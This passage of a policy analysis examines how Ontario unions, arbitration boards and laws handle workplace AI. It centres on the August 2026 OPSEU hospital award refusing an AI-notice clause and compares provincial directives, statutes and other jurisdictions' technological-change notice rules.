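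However, the savings can be smaller than they look. At the Ottawa Hospital, CUPE objected that doctors would have to edit their own reports. If 200 doctors each spent ten extra minutes a day editing, that would add up to about 33 hours a day, more than four full-time transcriptionists work, at a much higher hourly cost. Today's software makes fewer mistakes than the dictation programs of 2011, so the editing may take much less time. A hospital could measure the editing time in a pilot, and a union could reasonably ask to see the result before discussing job cuts.

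Employers can also cite labour shortages. Job Bank reported too few transcriptionists around Toronto in 2022–2024. A hospital with unfilled positions and a backlog of dictation had a good reason to buy software then, and would not have needed to lay anyone off. A strict ban on transferring work would have blocked that purchase. The later surplus shows that this reason can quickly stop applying, so a contract could allow software to do the work of positions the employer has tried and failed to fill, with a review each year.

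The last part of the case is better service. Ontario's Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees labour relations with civil servants, said AI gives the civil service tools to modernize and improve how it works, according to Torontovka. The Government of Canada's *AI Strategy for the Federal Public Service 2025-2027* promises "world-class services" and a more efficient workplace. These are aims rather than results, but services do need to improve. Dobbs and colleagues report that Canada fell from third to forty-second in a United Nations ranking of digital government over two decades. They recommend that public employers start with repetitive, low-risk tasks where AI can help existing staff, and plan early with unions for the jobs that will change.

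Employers and unions could both accept a contract that guarantees current staff continued employment and lets the number of jobs fall as people leave. The employer would save money more slowly but avoid most severance costs and the disruption of bumping. The union would still shrink, and it would have accepted fewer jobs on behalf of people who have not been hired yet.

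## The August 2026 hospital arbitration ruling

If hospitals refuse a union's demand for a job guarantee, notice of AI or a limit on monitoring, the union has to persuade an arbitration board. In 2026, OPSEU failed to persuade a board to accept its proposal on AI.

The three-member board, chaired by Colin Johnston, issued an award on August 17 that set the terms of a renewal agreement between OPSEU and a group of hospitals represented by the Ontario Hospital Association. According to Canadian HR Reporter, the agreement covers 14,000 allied health and paramedical employees in 65 bargaining units at 57 hospitals. It runs from April 1, 2025 to March 31, 2027, so more than two-thirds of the term had passed before the board ruled.

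OPSEU wanted the hospitals to notify it whenever they anticipated using AI. The proposal was one of about 20 non-wage issues before the board, which gave three reasons for refusing it:

1. The agreement's existing article on technological change is broad enough to capture changes related to AI, so it does not need new wording.
2. AI is now widespread in high-tech hospital equipment, and the technology often belongs to outside suppliers.
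3. A duty to give advance notice would burden the hospitals, which would find it close to impossible to comply.

This account of the reasons comes from press reports, not the award itself. Canadian HR Reporter gives the first reason in English. The other two come from Torontovka's Russian summary of the Global News story, so the board's wording may differ in emphasis.

The first reason could have been enough to reject the proposal, because a board that sees no need for new language does not have to consider how hard it would be for the hospitals to follow.

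### How a hospital board decides

Section 9(1.1) of HLDAA tells a board to consider every factor it finds relevant, including five criteria:

- the employer's ability to pay
- how far services might have to shrink if funding and taxes do not rise
- the economic situation in Ontario and in the hospital's municipality
- how the employees' terms and work compare with those of similar employees in the public and private sectors
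- the employer's ability to attract and keep qualified staff

None of these criteria mentions technology. A notice clause costs little beyond the staff time to write the notices, so the financial criteria hardly affect it. The comparison with similar employees matters more, because a board will want to know whether they already have such a clause.

Arbitrators have added principles of their own, which the Board of Arbitration's *Award* in the 2025 nurses' dispute sets out. The most important is replication, which means the board tries to write the agreement the two sides would have reached if they could have used a strike or lockout to break the deadlock. William Kaplan's Board of Arbitration (2026) settled terms for nurses and other staff at 210 nursing homes in the same summer as the OPSEU ruling. It also put replication first, and gave particular weight to what the parties had negotiated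 or been awarded over 16 earlier rounds.

Other principles help a board work out what free bargaining would have produced. Under comparability, it presumes that the parties would have agreed to terms close to those that similar unions and employers have accepted. Demonstrated need requires a real and significant practical problem that a change to the agreement would fix. Sheri Price, who chaired the nurses' board, linked this test to replication, reasoning that neither side would resort to a strike or lockout over a minor or hypothetical problem. Total compensation reflects how parties settle a whole package, so a large gain in one part leaves less for the rest. Under gradualism, boards prefer small steps to sudden changes.

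On AI, the board therefore has to judge whether hospital technologists and therapists would have stayed on strike until the hospitals promised notice of AI, and whether the hospitals would have given in. A union with about 20 non-wage demands would normally drop most of them to win a few. Because the law forbids these workers to strike, the board has to rely on evidence of an actual problem and on what other unions have won.

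### Why new language is hard to win

In 2025, the Board of Arbitration refused two major proposals from the nurses' union, ONA, for reasons much like those in the OPSEU case. The first would have set minimum numbers of registered nurses for 18 kinds of hospital unit. ONA called an expert witness who linked such ratios to less burnout and better results for patients, but the Board wanted proof that a problem existed and that this particular proposal was needed to solve it. Only two of the 127 hospitals met the ratio that ONA wanted for adult medical and surgical units, and only one of those met it both day and night.

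The agreement already had a process for workload complaints, and a letter requiring each hospital to meet the union every year about nurse staffing. Price's board treated these as a further reason to refuse, and noted that it had heard no evidence about how the yearly meetings had gone. A union that wants to replace an existing clause should therefore use it first and record how it fails.

ONA's second proposal would have stopped hospitals from giving registered nurses' work to employees outside the union's bargaining unit. The board found that the number of registered nurse positions had grown by almost 10% during the previous agreement. It described the mix of staff as a fundamental management right that employers would not readily give up, and an employer could make the same argument about its choice of equipment.

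But boards sometimes award new terms, even expensive ones. ONA won pay for the minutes that nurses spend briefing the next shift. The hospitals had called this a prohibitively expensive breakthrough, estimating that overtime rates for the work would add more than 2.6% to total compensation in the first year. Price's board ordered payment at the ordinary rate for the shift, reasoning that few norms are stronger than paying people for time worked and that other hospital employees already had this right. OPSEU's AI proposal would probably have cost far less, but no such norm supported it.

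Smaller awards follow the same pattern. At a small community hospital, another board chaired by Price added a premium of $2 an hour for supervising nursing students because similar hospitals had made it standard, according to *RPN and Skilled Trades Adjustments at a Small Community Hospital* (2026) by Mathews Dinsdale, a law firm that advises employers. In April 2026, an arbitrator rewrote the infectious disease clause for food service workers at Runnymede Healthcare Centre in Toronto, according to Canadian HR Reporter's *Pandemic pay locked in* (2026). The new wording protects the pay and seniority of employees who must quarantine in future outbreaks, a problem that was no longer hypothetical after COVID-19.

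Johnston has awarded new contract language in other cases. He chaired five boards that decided local disputes between ONA and individual hospitals in March 2026, according to Mathews Dinsdale's *HLDAA Interest Arbitration* (2026) for hospitals. Two of the boards adopted wording already used at other hospitals. In London, the board found a genuine need to control the rising cost of weekend premiums and limited them when nurses swap shifts. The refusal of OPSEU's proposal therefore does not appear to reflect a general unwillingness to change contracts.

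These principles make it harder for a union to win a first AI clause. If no hospital agreement contains one, the union has no norm to cite and is less likely to be awarded the clause. Most of the obvious comparators are other hospital unions that cannot strike either, so boards often compare one arbitrated agreement with another. ONA argued similarly in the nursing-home case that arbitrated outcomes had distorted free bargaining. According to the employers in that case, the union is also challenging HLDAA's constitutionality in court. In the Ontario Nurses' Association's *Ontario Nurses Association condemns hospital arbitration decision as a betrayal*, ONA's president, Erin Ariss, said Price's decision on the hospitals "sets a new low in the history of bargaining".

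The demand for evidence also works against a union that wants to act early, because it may not be able to show harm from an AI system until the hospital has installed the system and reorganized work around it. But the same test also protects employees. In 2025 the hospitals asked to narrow the premium for nurses called back to work, pointing to a rise in call-back hours and grievances. The board refused because those increases did not prove that anyone was misapplying the clause. Similarly, OPSEU may not be able to prove a need by pointing to a large number of AI grievances unless it can show what went wrong.

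### What the existing article covers

The board's first reason depends on Article 12, the technological change article in Hawkesbury and District General Hospital's 2022–2025 agreement. Since the board saw no need to change the article, its wording should carry over to the renewed agreement.

Article 12 applies to "any technological changes", and a hospital would have trouble arguing that a new AI system is not one. The board was right to that extent. General wording can cover unforeseen inventions, and a special clause for every new technology would soon clutter the agreement.

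But the duty to give notice still depends on a decision by the hospital and a significant change in employees' status. OPSEU's proposal would have required notice earlier, when the hospital anticipated using AI, even if no employee's status would change. The examples below are hypothetical.

| What the hospital does | Notice under Article 12? | Notice under OPSEU's proposal? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys AI that screens laboratory slides and eliminates two technologist positions | Yes, once it has decided | Yes, probably earlier |
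| Uses AI to compare how quickly technologists complete scans | Probably not | Yes |
| Adds AI that prompts technologists to repeat unclear images | Probably not | Yes |
| Considers an AI scheduling system but has not chosen one | No | Probably |
| Renews an email filter that uses AI | No | Yes, if read literally |
| Receives an update with an AI feature that the supplier has not disclosed | No | Probably not, because the hospital did not anticipate it |

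The second and third rows show the gap between the two. An employee whose hospital begins timing her scans keeps her job, hours and pay, but she may work under much more pressure. This kind of monitoring was one of Hornick's main worries, and Article 12 probably does not require the hospital to notify the union of it. The finding that the article covers AI is therefore correct about the technology but does not resolve OPSEU's concern about uses that leave employees' status unchanged.

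The refusal could still be right, because OPSEU had to show that the gap causes a real problem in hospitals. The press reports do not describe the evidence it presented. If the union relied mainly on possible future harm, the refusal follows from the ordinary test. If it gave examples of hospitals introducing monitoring tools without telling anyone, the board's first reason looks weaker.

The first and third reasons are also hard to reconcile. If Article 12 already requires notice of AI, hospitals must be able to give that notice at least sometimes. Only the additional notice OPSEU wanted, about AI that does not change anyone's status, could be close to impossible to give. But in that case, Article 12 does not cover everything OPSEU proposed. The more convincing version of the board's position is that hospitals already have to report the most serious changes, and that OPSEU had not shown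 enough need for the rest.

### Suppliers' property and the burden of notice

The second reason is factually plausible, since hospitals buy scanners, laboratory analyzers and software from outside companies that commonly own the AI inside them. It is less clear why this ownership should affect notice. A supplier may be entitled to keep its code and training data secret, but a hospital can tell a union that a scanner contains AI without revealing either, and suppliers often advertise that it does. Ownership would be a much better objection to a clause requiring the hospital to explain exactly how a system reaches its results.

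The difficulty is greater when a supplier adds AI in an update without telling the hospital. But OPSEU's proposal applied when a hospital "anticipated" using AI. A hospital cannot anticipate a feature it has not been told about, so on that reading it would not have broken the agreement. The hospitals could reply that the union would file grievances over what they should have known, and that they would have to question every supplier to be safe.

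An employer also needs to know on which day its duty starts, and "anticipated" doesn't make that clear. A department head who returns from a trade show hoping to buy an AI system arguably anticipates using it. Kaiser's managers had the same objection to involvement from a project's inception.

The spread of AI supports both sides, because it increases the number of notices but also the number of employees affected, which makes information more useful to the union. Suppose, hypothetically, that each of the 57 hospitals installs 200 devices or updates a year that contain some AI, and that only five of the 200 affect employees in an important way. OPSEU's proposal would produce 11,400 notices a year, and the union could study only a small fraction of them. A clause limited to the five at each hospital would produce 285. A hospital could count its own purchases to give a board real figures.

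The objection about burden therefore seems sound against the proposal as the press described it, which apparently had no exception for trivial uses of AI. It is much weaker against the general idea of telling the union about AI.

### Whether a narrower clause would do better

OPSEU could avoid most of these problems by asking for notice only of AI that changes employees' tasks, collects data about employees or helps make decisions about them. A hospital might have to give the union 60 days' notice before first using a system it knows contains such AI. If it learned of the AI later, it might have to notify the union within 14 days of finding out.

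This version would exclude email filters and most built-in features of scanners. The word "knows" would protect a hospital whose supplier kept quiet. It could also reward a hospital for not asking, so the clause should require the hospital to ask the supplier before each major purchase. The hospital would not have to hand over any of the supplier's code.

OPSEU could also ask for regular reports on AI use instead of advance notice. In the 2024 central awards, CUPE and SEIU, another health care union, won mandatory reporting on the hospitals' use of temporary staffing agencies, according to CUPE's *65,000 Ontario hospital workers awarded 6% wage increase, benefit improvements*. OPSEU could cite this to show that hospitals can work under a duty to inform a union about a management decision. The comparison is imperfect because a hospital gets an invoice for every agency worker, while an AI feature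 may not appear separately on any bill. A report would also come too late to influence a purchase, but it would take little work and give the union evidence for the next round of bargaining.

The narrower clause answers the second and third reasons but not the first. To persuade a board to award either clause, OPSEU would still need to show that hospitals have introduced AI that harmed or disrupted its members without triggering Article 12. Five or six well-documented cases from different hospitals would probably help more than general research on AI. For instance, the union could show that a hospital began timing scans in March, technologists discovered it in June, and the hospital refused to discuss it because nobody's status had changed.

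Boards can also trim a proposal. In 2025, ONA asked that hospitals post vacancies within 30 days, and Price's board ordered 60. But the same board rejected ONA's proposed staffing ratios rather than remove their most extreme feature, the cancellation of non-urgent care whenever a hospital fell short. ONA had suggested that the board order the ratios and leave enforcement for later talks. It seems easier to persuade a board to change a number than to redesign a clause, so OPSEU would be unwise to present a broad proposal and hope for a narrow award.

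The union has little time to prepare, because the next round can begin at the end of December 2026. The refusal is also now part of the bargaining history. In the nursing-home case, the employers cited decades of failed demands for hospital-level pay as evidence that free bargaining would never have produced it. A single refusal is much weaker evidence, but proposing the same wording again and losing would strengthen the hospitals' case.

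### What the finding is worth in a grievance

The ruling still helps OPSEU in one kind of dispute. If a hospital claims that a new AI system is an equipment upgrade and not a technological change, the union can answer that a board has already read the article as covering AI. If the hospitals themselves argued for that reading before the board, they would have even more trouble denying it later.

The finding would not bind a grievance arbitrator, but the reasons behind a clause can matter decades later. In 2025 the hospitals defended unpaid reporting time by claiming that the 1981 board had awarded it in exchange for shorter shifts. Price's board replied that nobody could know, because the 1981 board had given no reasons. Johnston's board explained why it left Article 12 unchanged, so both sides can cite its reasons.

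If a hospital buys AI to screen laboratory slides and eliminates two technologists' positions without giving notice, the finding should help OPSEU. The union could claim the discussion that Article 12 requires, and the technologists could claim their own notice at the earliest reasonable time if they had at least a year's service.

Training may be a more useful claim. The article entitles affected employees to a period of training when a new method of operation requires "new or greater skills" than they have. Because this provision does not repeat the condition about status, the remaining technologists, who must learn to recognize the software's mistakes, could argue that they qualify even though their jobs are safe. The hospital would reply that "affected employees" means those whose status has changed, since the whole article deals with such changes. The union's reading is reasonable, but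 an arbitrator could reject it.

The finding does little to help the union at the hospital that times its technologists' scans, because the union would still have to prove a significant change in status. The timing might eventually lead to discipline, but an arbitrator would probably want more than that possibility.

The ruling could even hurt the union in some cases. Article 12 requires advance notice only "so far as is practicable", so a hospital that gave notice late could quote the board's view that advance notice of AI is close to impossible. OPSEU should answer that the board was discussing a much broader duty, to give notice of any anticipated use of AI. A hospital that has chosen a system, signed a contract and planned layoffs knows enough to give notice.

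### Other health care awards in 2025 and 2026

Few arbitrators in Ontario health care seem to have ruled on AI. Of the awards below, only the OPSEU one is known to have addressed AI.

| Award | Employees | AI |
|---|---|---|
| ONA and 127 hospitals, September 2025 | About 62,000 nurses and other professionals | Not mentioned |
| SEIU and 32 hospitals, December 2025 | About 16,000 clerical and service staff | Not among the published key terms |
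| Seven awards at individual hospitals, March and April 2026 | Nurses, service workers and food service staff | None in Mathews Dinsdale's summaries |
| ONA and 210 nursing homes, summer 2026 | More than 4,000 nurses and other staff | Not among the proposals that the board summarized |
| OPSEU and 57 hospitals, August 2026 | 14,000 allied health and paramedical staff | Notice proposal refused |

The other unions may still have raised AI, despite the silence. Price's and Kaplan's awards both dismissed every proposal they did not specifically address, so a short AI proposal could have been rejected without being mentioned. Law firms' summaries focus on the terms a board grants, and five of the seven individual hospital awards dealt only with local issues such as scheduling and premiums.

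Health care boards also focus much of their work on money. Mathews Dinsdale's *HLDAA Interest Arbitration* (2026) covers 36 decisions for retirement and long-term care homes from March to June and describes a yearly raise of 3.5% as the firmly established norm. A union with an unusual demand has to explain why the board should depart from such a settled pattern.

The SEIU award may matter most for the next few years because it covers clerical staff, whose work is among the most exposed to AI, and runs to December 31, 2028. According to Mathews Dinsdale's *32 Hospitals, 16,000 Employees*, the board added a new article on domestic and sexual violence. ONA's hospital agreement already had one, so this was another board extending a protection that comparable employees had. If the award contains nothing on AI, these clerical workers will depend on older clauses about technology and layoffs for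 another two years, unless the parties agree to something sooner.

CUPE's hospital council, OCHU-CUPE, did express concern about the growing use of AI before its own round of talks, in the news release *Union begins hospital contract talks for 45000 hospital workers today*. But an arbitrator can rule only on what the parties put forward, and a concern raised in a news release is not a contract proposal.

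### How far the ruling reaches

The dispute reached the board because the hospitals had not agreed to OPSEU's proposal, and the board saw no need to impose it. The ruling does not establish that the hospitals would reject every clause on AI. The board's task was to estimate what free bargaining would have produced, so it did not have to decide whether notice would be good policy for hospitals or their staff.

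Some employers have agreed to AI terms. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette's *Pittsburgh nurses win AI guiderails as use of the technology soars* (2026) reported in November that nurses at Allegheny General Hospital had won AI protections in a new contract. According to Phan Nay, unions in British Columbia reported resistance to AI clauses in talks for longshore workers, health care workers and teachers, but film workers there already have them. The disagreement is about particular industries and clauses, so one hospital award cannot settle it for all of them.

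The award legally binds only OPSEU and the participating hospitals, not York University, the City of Toronto or the LCBO. Another hospital arbitration board could reach a different conclusion on different evidence. Employers can still cite the award, and it will carry the most weight in hospitals. In the 2025 nurses' case, the hospitals called OPSEU's agreement the most relevant comparison for ONA's on one issue. ONA's hospital agreement also ends on March 31, 2027. If the nurses propose notice of AI, the hospitals can cite the OPSEU award in response.

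Contracts elsewhere in the public sector could also influence hospital awards. Price's board generally preferred to compare hospital staff with other hospital staff, but for the 2026 raise it looked at LCBO, workers' compensation and civil service employees, some of whom had gone on strike. It saw no reason to think nurses would have settled for less. If OPSEU's LCBO members, who can strike, won a clause requiring notice of AI in 2027, the union could present it to the next hospital board as evidence of what free bargaining produces. The hospitals would no doubt argue that liquor stores don't use medical technology, so a clause about scheduling or monitoring, which both workplaces have, would be more useful to the union.

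## What Ontario law and government policy already require

Ontario law does not require hospitals to give OPSEU notice of AI, so the union needed an arbitration board to get it. The province has the power to regulate AI in nearly every public body but had not used it by autumn 2026. Employees whose contracts don't cover AI therefore depend on a government directive that binds only some employers, a disclosure rule for job postings, and older laws on monitoring, discrimination, safety and layoffs.

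### The directive for ministries and agencies

The Government of Ontario's *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Directive* took effect on December 1, 2024. It binds ministries and provincial agencies, so it covers OPSEU's members in the civil service and at the LCBO. It does not bind hospitals, universities, school boards or cities, where CUPE has most of its Ontario members. On its web page about the *Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act*, the province tells those employers only that they "can use" the directive's principles in their own policies.

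A ministry that wants to use AI to sort housing benefit applications, for example, must first write down the problem it wants to solve and decide whether AI is justified. It must then identify and rate the risks, apply controls in proportion to them, and keep the assessment up to date. If the AI helps decide who gets the benefit, the ministry must tell the public and give people a way to ask about it. Each year, it must also report its AI uses and their risks to the ministry in charge of the directive.

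The directive offers much less to the clerks who used to sort the applications. Under its principles, both the public and public servants should receive information about how the government uses AI and have a way to raise concerns, but the detailed disclosure rules cover only the public. The directive doesn't require a ministry to notify a union, consult it about jobs or retrain anyone. Employees must follow the directive.

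It is also unclear how far the directive applies to software that manages staff. The directive covers AI that a ministry uses to develop, deliver or make decisions about a government "policy, program, or service". Software that scores clerks' productivity does not clearly fit that description, although the government's technology staff must also assess AI in shared computer systems.

The government enforces the directive internally. Deputy ministers and agency heads are responsible for compliance, and a cabinet committee can grant exemptions in exceptional circumstances. The government's chief information security officer can stop an activity, but only over an imminent security risk. The directive sets no fines and creates no outside body to hear complaints. OPSEU could still cite a breach of the directive in a grievance, and an arbitrator deciding whether a manager acted reasonably might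 consider it relevant that the ministry had skipped its own risk assessment. But the directive is not part of the collective agreement, so breaking it is not in itself a breach of contract.

Officials must review the directive at least every two years, so the first review was due by about December 2026. Cabinet could use a review to add a duty to consult unions without passing a law.

The directive may be most useful to OPSEU for now as a source of information. The province publishes an inventory of AI tools in the civil service, according to the Government of Ontario's *Using AI to better serve people in Ontario*. A bargaining committee could start from that list instead of asking members to guess which programs contain AI.

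### A statute without AI regulations

A 2024 statute, the Enhancing Digital Security and Trust Act, could reach many more employers. The legislature passed it as part of the Government of Ontario's *Strengthening Cyber Security and Building Trust in the Public Sector Act, 2024* (2024). It covers ministries, hospitals, universities, colleges, cities and other public bodies subject to Ontario's two freedom of information laws, along with school boards and children's aid societies.

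The sections on AI came into force on January 29, 2025, under the Government of Ontario's *Order in Council 361/2025* (2025). They changed nothing in practice, because they apply only to public bodies that cabinet names in a regulation, and only in the circumstances the regulation describes. A hospital named in a regulation would have to inform the public about its AI, set up an accountability framework and manage the risks. Cabinet could also require a person to oversee a system, or prohibit a use of AI. A single regulation could therefore ban emotion recognition in every public hospital, while CUPE would otherwise have to negotiate a ban one agreement at a time.

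On March 23, 2026, the province filed two regulations under the Act, one on cyber security and the other on school boards that share students' data with software companies. Neither covers AI, an omission that Hicks Morley's *New Public Sector Cybersecurity Governance & Student Digital Information Transparency Obligations* (2026), a law firm's update for employers, called notable. Since July 1, many hospitals have had to report a critical cyber security incident within 72 hours of confirming it, but they do not have to report buying an AI system.

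In April, Christopher Parsons, research director at the office of Ontario's privacy commissioner, called the Act "no more than an empty shell" (Urosevic, 2026, *Ontario's AI Law is an 'empty shell', privacy watchdog warns*). He praised the effort but said the key protections had to come from regulations or standards. That summer, the Government of Ontario still said it was considering AI requirements for the broader public sector.

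Even if regulations are made, they might not help employees much. The Act's disclosure duties are mainly to the public, and it creates no right to sue for negligence. It also provides that a breach "does not affect the validity" of a decision, so if a hospital used a prohibited system to choose whom to dismiss, the Act alone would not cancel the dismissal.

The privacy commissioner and the Ontario Human Rights Commission published joint principles on AI in January 2026. Global News reports that they called their guidance "urgent and pressing" because the government's rules were unfinished. Scassa, a law professor, writes that the principles fill a gap left by the province's delay. The principles are recommendations, but Lerners' *AI Governance Reimagined* reports that the two regulators have said they will use them to assess how organizations adopt AI. A hospital that ignored the principles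 would be in a weaker position if an employee later complained of discrimination.

The 2024 law also changed the province's privacy statute. Since July 2025, ministries, hospitals and universities have normally had to write an assessment before collecting personal information. The assessment must state the purpose, why the information is necessary and the legal authority to collect it. This resembles the impact assessment in CUPE's guide, but it has two large gaps for employees. The privacy statute excludes many records about employment and labour relations, so an employer may argue that data about its staff is exempt. The 2024 amendments also did not change the separate privacy law for cities and school boards.

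### Job postings and monitoring policies

Ontario's Employment Standards Act, 2000, which sets minimum working conditions, has two disclosure rules that are relevant to AI. Both apply to employers with 25 or more employees.

Since January 1, 2026, these employers have had to state in publicly advertised job postings whether they use AI to screen, assess or select applicants. One sentence is enough, and the employer does not have to name the product, explain how it ranks people or offer human review. Policy Options' *Workplace AI is writing the rules. Workers need to see them* (2026), an opinion article, calls the rule a sensible first step but objects that it leaves out AI that assigns work, measures performance, sets targets or triggers discipline.

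The rule also does not cover postings open only to existing employees, and many public-sector agreements require employers to offer vacancies internally first. The rule would not require a hospital to disclose that it used AI to rank its own clerks for an internally posted promotion.

The monitoring rule is older and more useful to current staff. By March 1 each year, an employer must have a written policy stating whether it monitors employees electronically. If it does, the policy must describe how and in what circumstances it monitors them, and for what purposes it may use the information. The employer must give employees a copy within 30 days. The rule applies whether or not the software uses AI, which avoids arguments over what counts as AI.

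If a hospital began using software to time technologists' scans in June, it would have to describe the practice in its policy by the following March. Article 12 of OPSEU's hospital agreement probably requires no notice of such monitoring, so the statute requires more disclosure than the contract. But the technologists might not learn of the timing until nine months after it began. The Act also expressly leaves the employer free to use what it collects, so a hospital could comply fully by writing that it times every scan and may use the results for discipline.

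Neither disclosure rule seems to protect OPSEU's members in ministries or at the LCBO, because the Act exempts the Crown and its agencies from most of its standards, apparently including these two. The disclosure rules and the AI directive therefore cover largely different employers. For example, the directive applies to civil servants but not to hospital technologists, who have a statutory right to see their employer's monitoring policy.

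### Safety, discrimination and layoffs

The Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination in employment, whether a manager or software makes the decision. An employee would have trouble proving discrimination without the employer's data, as with a grievance over bias.

The Occupational Health and Safety Act requires most workplaces with at least 20 workers to have a joint health and safety committee. If a hospital's committee recommends in writing that the hospital slow down a system that sets an unsafe pace, the hospital must respond in writing within 21 days and give reasons for anything it rejects. Many technology committees have no right to such a response. The health and safety committee cannot force the hospital to agree, and the right covers only health and safety, so it would not help a transcriptionist whose job is about to be eliminated.

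The Employment Standards Act requires employers to give notice of termination or pay in its place, generally one week for each year of service up to eight. An employer that ends 50 or more jobs at one establishment within four weeks must give at least eight weeks' notice, and more for larger cuts. The imaginary hospital would be eliminating five transcription jobs, far fewer than 50. CUPE's hospital agreement gives much better protection than the law because it requires five months' notice of layoff.

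### Notice of technological change

Ontario's Labour Relations Act, 1995, does not require employers to notify a union of technological change, and the Hospital Labour Disputes Arbitration Act (HLDAA) adds no such duty for hospitals. Unions have to obtain a notice requirement in their contracts. Several other Canadian labour laws do require notice.

The strongest rule on technological change is in the Canada Labour Code, which governs federally regulated industries such as banks, airlines and railways. An employer with a collective agreement must give the union 120 days' notice of a technological change likely to affect the working conditions or job security of a "significant number" of employees. The union can then ask the federal labour board for permission to reopen bargaining mid-contract. Once the union applies, the employer generally cannot make the change until the board refuses permission,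 the two sides agree, or a strike or lockout becomes legal. If the employer gave no notice, the board can halt the change for up to 120 days and reinstate displaced employees with back pay.

The table applies the notice periods to the hypothetical rollout of note-taking software on October 4, 2027, as if each law covered the hospital.

| Law | Minimum notice | Latest date for notice | What can follow |
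|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Labour Code | 120 days | June 6 | The union seeks permission to reopen bargaining |
| Manitoba | 90 days | July 6 | The union seeks to reopen bargaining |
| Saskatchewan | 90 days | July 6 | Bargaining over a plan for affected employees |
| British Columbia | 60 days | August 5 | Talks on an adjustment plan |
| Ontario | None | None | Whatever the contract provides |

All four laws with a notice period require notice only if the change affects a significant number of employees. Five transcriptionists may not be enough in a hospital with thousands of staff, so the union might get no notice under any of these laws. The federal definition also requires equipment or material of a different kind from what the employer used before, so an AI feature added in an update to an existing X-ray system might not qualify. British Columbia's wording is broader and covers any "measure,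 policy, practice or change", not only technology.

Even so, British Columbia's unions do not consider their law sufficient. According to Phan Nay, they asked the government to add language on AI during a 2024 review of the province's labour code. A general duty to give notice helps a union learn about large changes, but it does not limit monitoring or give the union a say in small changes.

Ontario also could not simply apply the federal rule to hospitals. The rule works partly because the union may eventually strike over the change, and hospital employees cannot strike. The province would instead have to let an arbitrator settle the dispute mid-contract, which hospitals would probably object to more than giving notice.

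### What the government and the opposition say

The Treasury Board Secretariat told Global News that the civil service uses AI to encourage innovation while keeping its use safe and responsible, according to Torontovka. The directive partly supports this claim by requiring ministries to assess risks and report their uses of AI. But "responsible" in the directive refers mostly to privacy, security, bias and public trust, so a ministry could meet every requirement and still eliminate a whole classification of clerks.

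The office of Treasury Board president Kinga Surma left the unions' concerns to bargaining. That is reasonable for the civil service, where the province is the employer and the union can strike. It is less satisfactory for hospitals, because the replication principle makes arbitration boards reluctant to create new protections. If the legislature also leaves the subject to bargaining, hospital employees may wait a long time for those protections.

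Jamie West, the NDP's labour critic, replied that the government was taking no urgent measures to protect workers. West accused Premier Doug Ford of focusing on data centres and attracting American technology companies, and called it unacceptable to throw workers into chaos while they are trying to adapt. West has a point about the missing regulations. But in the remarks Torontovka reported, West did not name a specific law the NDP would pass, so unions can learn little from them about what would change under a different government.

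Six weeks later, the province released an industrial strategy for AI. Casaletto (2026) reported its targets in *Ontario unveils AI strategy, new rules for data centres*: more than 115,000 AI-related jobs by 2031 and AI adoption by 65% of businesses. According to the Canadian Shield Institute's *Ontario AI Industrial Strategy*, the province is relying on frameworks, some of them still to come, rather than AI legislation to build public trust. The institute, which studies Canada's economic independence, praised the training commitments as among the clearest it had seen in government AI policy. It also found the strategy weak on worker protections and said it did not address how AI might displace existing work. The jobs target does not resolve that concern, because a laid-off hospital clerk may not qualify for a job at an AI company.

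### The federal strategy and council

Prime Minister Mark Carney announced a national AI strategy on June 4, 2026. *5 things you need to know about Canada's new AI strategy* (Baxter, 2026) reports that the strategy promises to protect workers but gives few timelines or details. The Government of Canada's *Overview of Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* lists modern privacy laws, access to AI training for everyone and the development of "pro-worker" technologies among its aims. The law firm Torys (2026) told employers that the strategy also envisions sector-based alliances of employers, unions and colleges to identify skill gaps and coordinate training.

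NUPGE, a national federation of public-sector unions, agreed with the federal AI strategy's aim that workers should help shape how their workplaces adopt AI. But it objected in *Dangerous gaps in federal government AI strategy* (2026) that the strategy contained nothing on stronger labour laws or employment standards. NUPGE wants laws that make it easier to join a union and to bargain over new technology. In July it took its concerns to a reception for provincial premiers, who have more power than Ottawa over most public-sector workplaces. NUPGE (2026) reported that its president, Bert Blundon, called for impact assessments, consultation, openness about costs and ways to shut systems down. The premiers of British Columbia and New Brunswick attended, but Ontario's did not.

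The federal government has also set up an Artificial Intelligence and Labour Advisory Council. The council, which can only advise, includes representatives of 12 unions, the AI minister, the secretary of state for labour and a senator. At its first meeting, in September, CUPE asked for employers to notify and consult unions before introducing AI, and to negotiate if it would affect jobs or working conditions. CUPE also wants Bill C-36, a federal privacy bill, to ban biometric and emotion recognition at work, as well as automated decisions on matters such as discipline and dismissal.

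Most of these measures would not cover employees in Ontario's hospitals, schools and city halls. Bill C-36's privacy rules for workers and the Canada Labour Code's duty to give notice apply only to workers under federal jurisdiction. Some CUPE members would benefit, such as Air Canada's flight attendants. The bill might affect a hospital technologist in Hawkesbury indirectly if it changed how private suppliers handle personal data, but it would not regulate how the hospital manages her.

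Employment Insurance is different because the federal government runs it for employees in every province. A laid-off transcriptionist in Ottawa would qualify for the improvements CUPE asked the council for on the same terms as a laid-off bank clerk. Federal training money could also reach provincial workplaces, especially if the planned alliances include health care. These measures would help people cope with AI's effects on their jobs, but they wouldn't give a union a say before a hospital buys AI software.

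### How law and contracts compare

A law can cover people whom a contract leaves out, such as job applicants, managers and non-union employees. It can also cover workers in a small library local that would never win an AI clause on its own. So far, though, Ontario's AI rules cover only parts of the public sector.

Cabinet can act much faster than unions and employers can bargain, because it can make a regulation without a vote in the legislature. But the two regulations of March 2026 came 16 months after the Act passed, and OPSEU's hospital award came more than 16 months after the start of the agreement it settled, so neither route has kept up with the technology. A contract is harder to weaken than the province's directive, because an employer normally needs the union's consent to change a clause before the agreement expires, while the province can rewrite its directive at any time.

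Contracts clearly offer stronger enforcement than government policy. An arbitrator can cancel a decision that breaks a clause and award back pay, but a clerk who discovers that a ministry skipped its AI risk assessment has no comparable remedy. The Employment Standards Act falls somewhere between the two, because unionized employees usually enforce it through the grievance procedure as if it were part of their agreement. But in those grievances an arbitrator can enforce only what the Act requires, which for monitoring is little more than an accurate policy.

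In its next talks with the LCBO, OPSEU could propose making compliance with the AI directive, including any later amendments, a term of the collective agreement. The LCBO must follow the directive anyway, so the clause would add few new duties. The agency would probably object to having an arbitrator judge its risk assessments, and the clause would not give the union notice or protect anyone's job. But it would let employees enforce rules that only the government can enforce now, and an employer that says it already uses AI responsibly would have some trouble explaining a refusal.

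## AI language in other contracts

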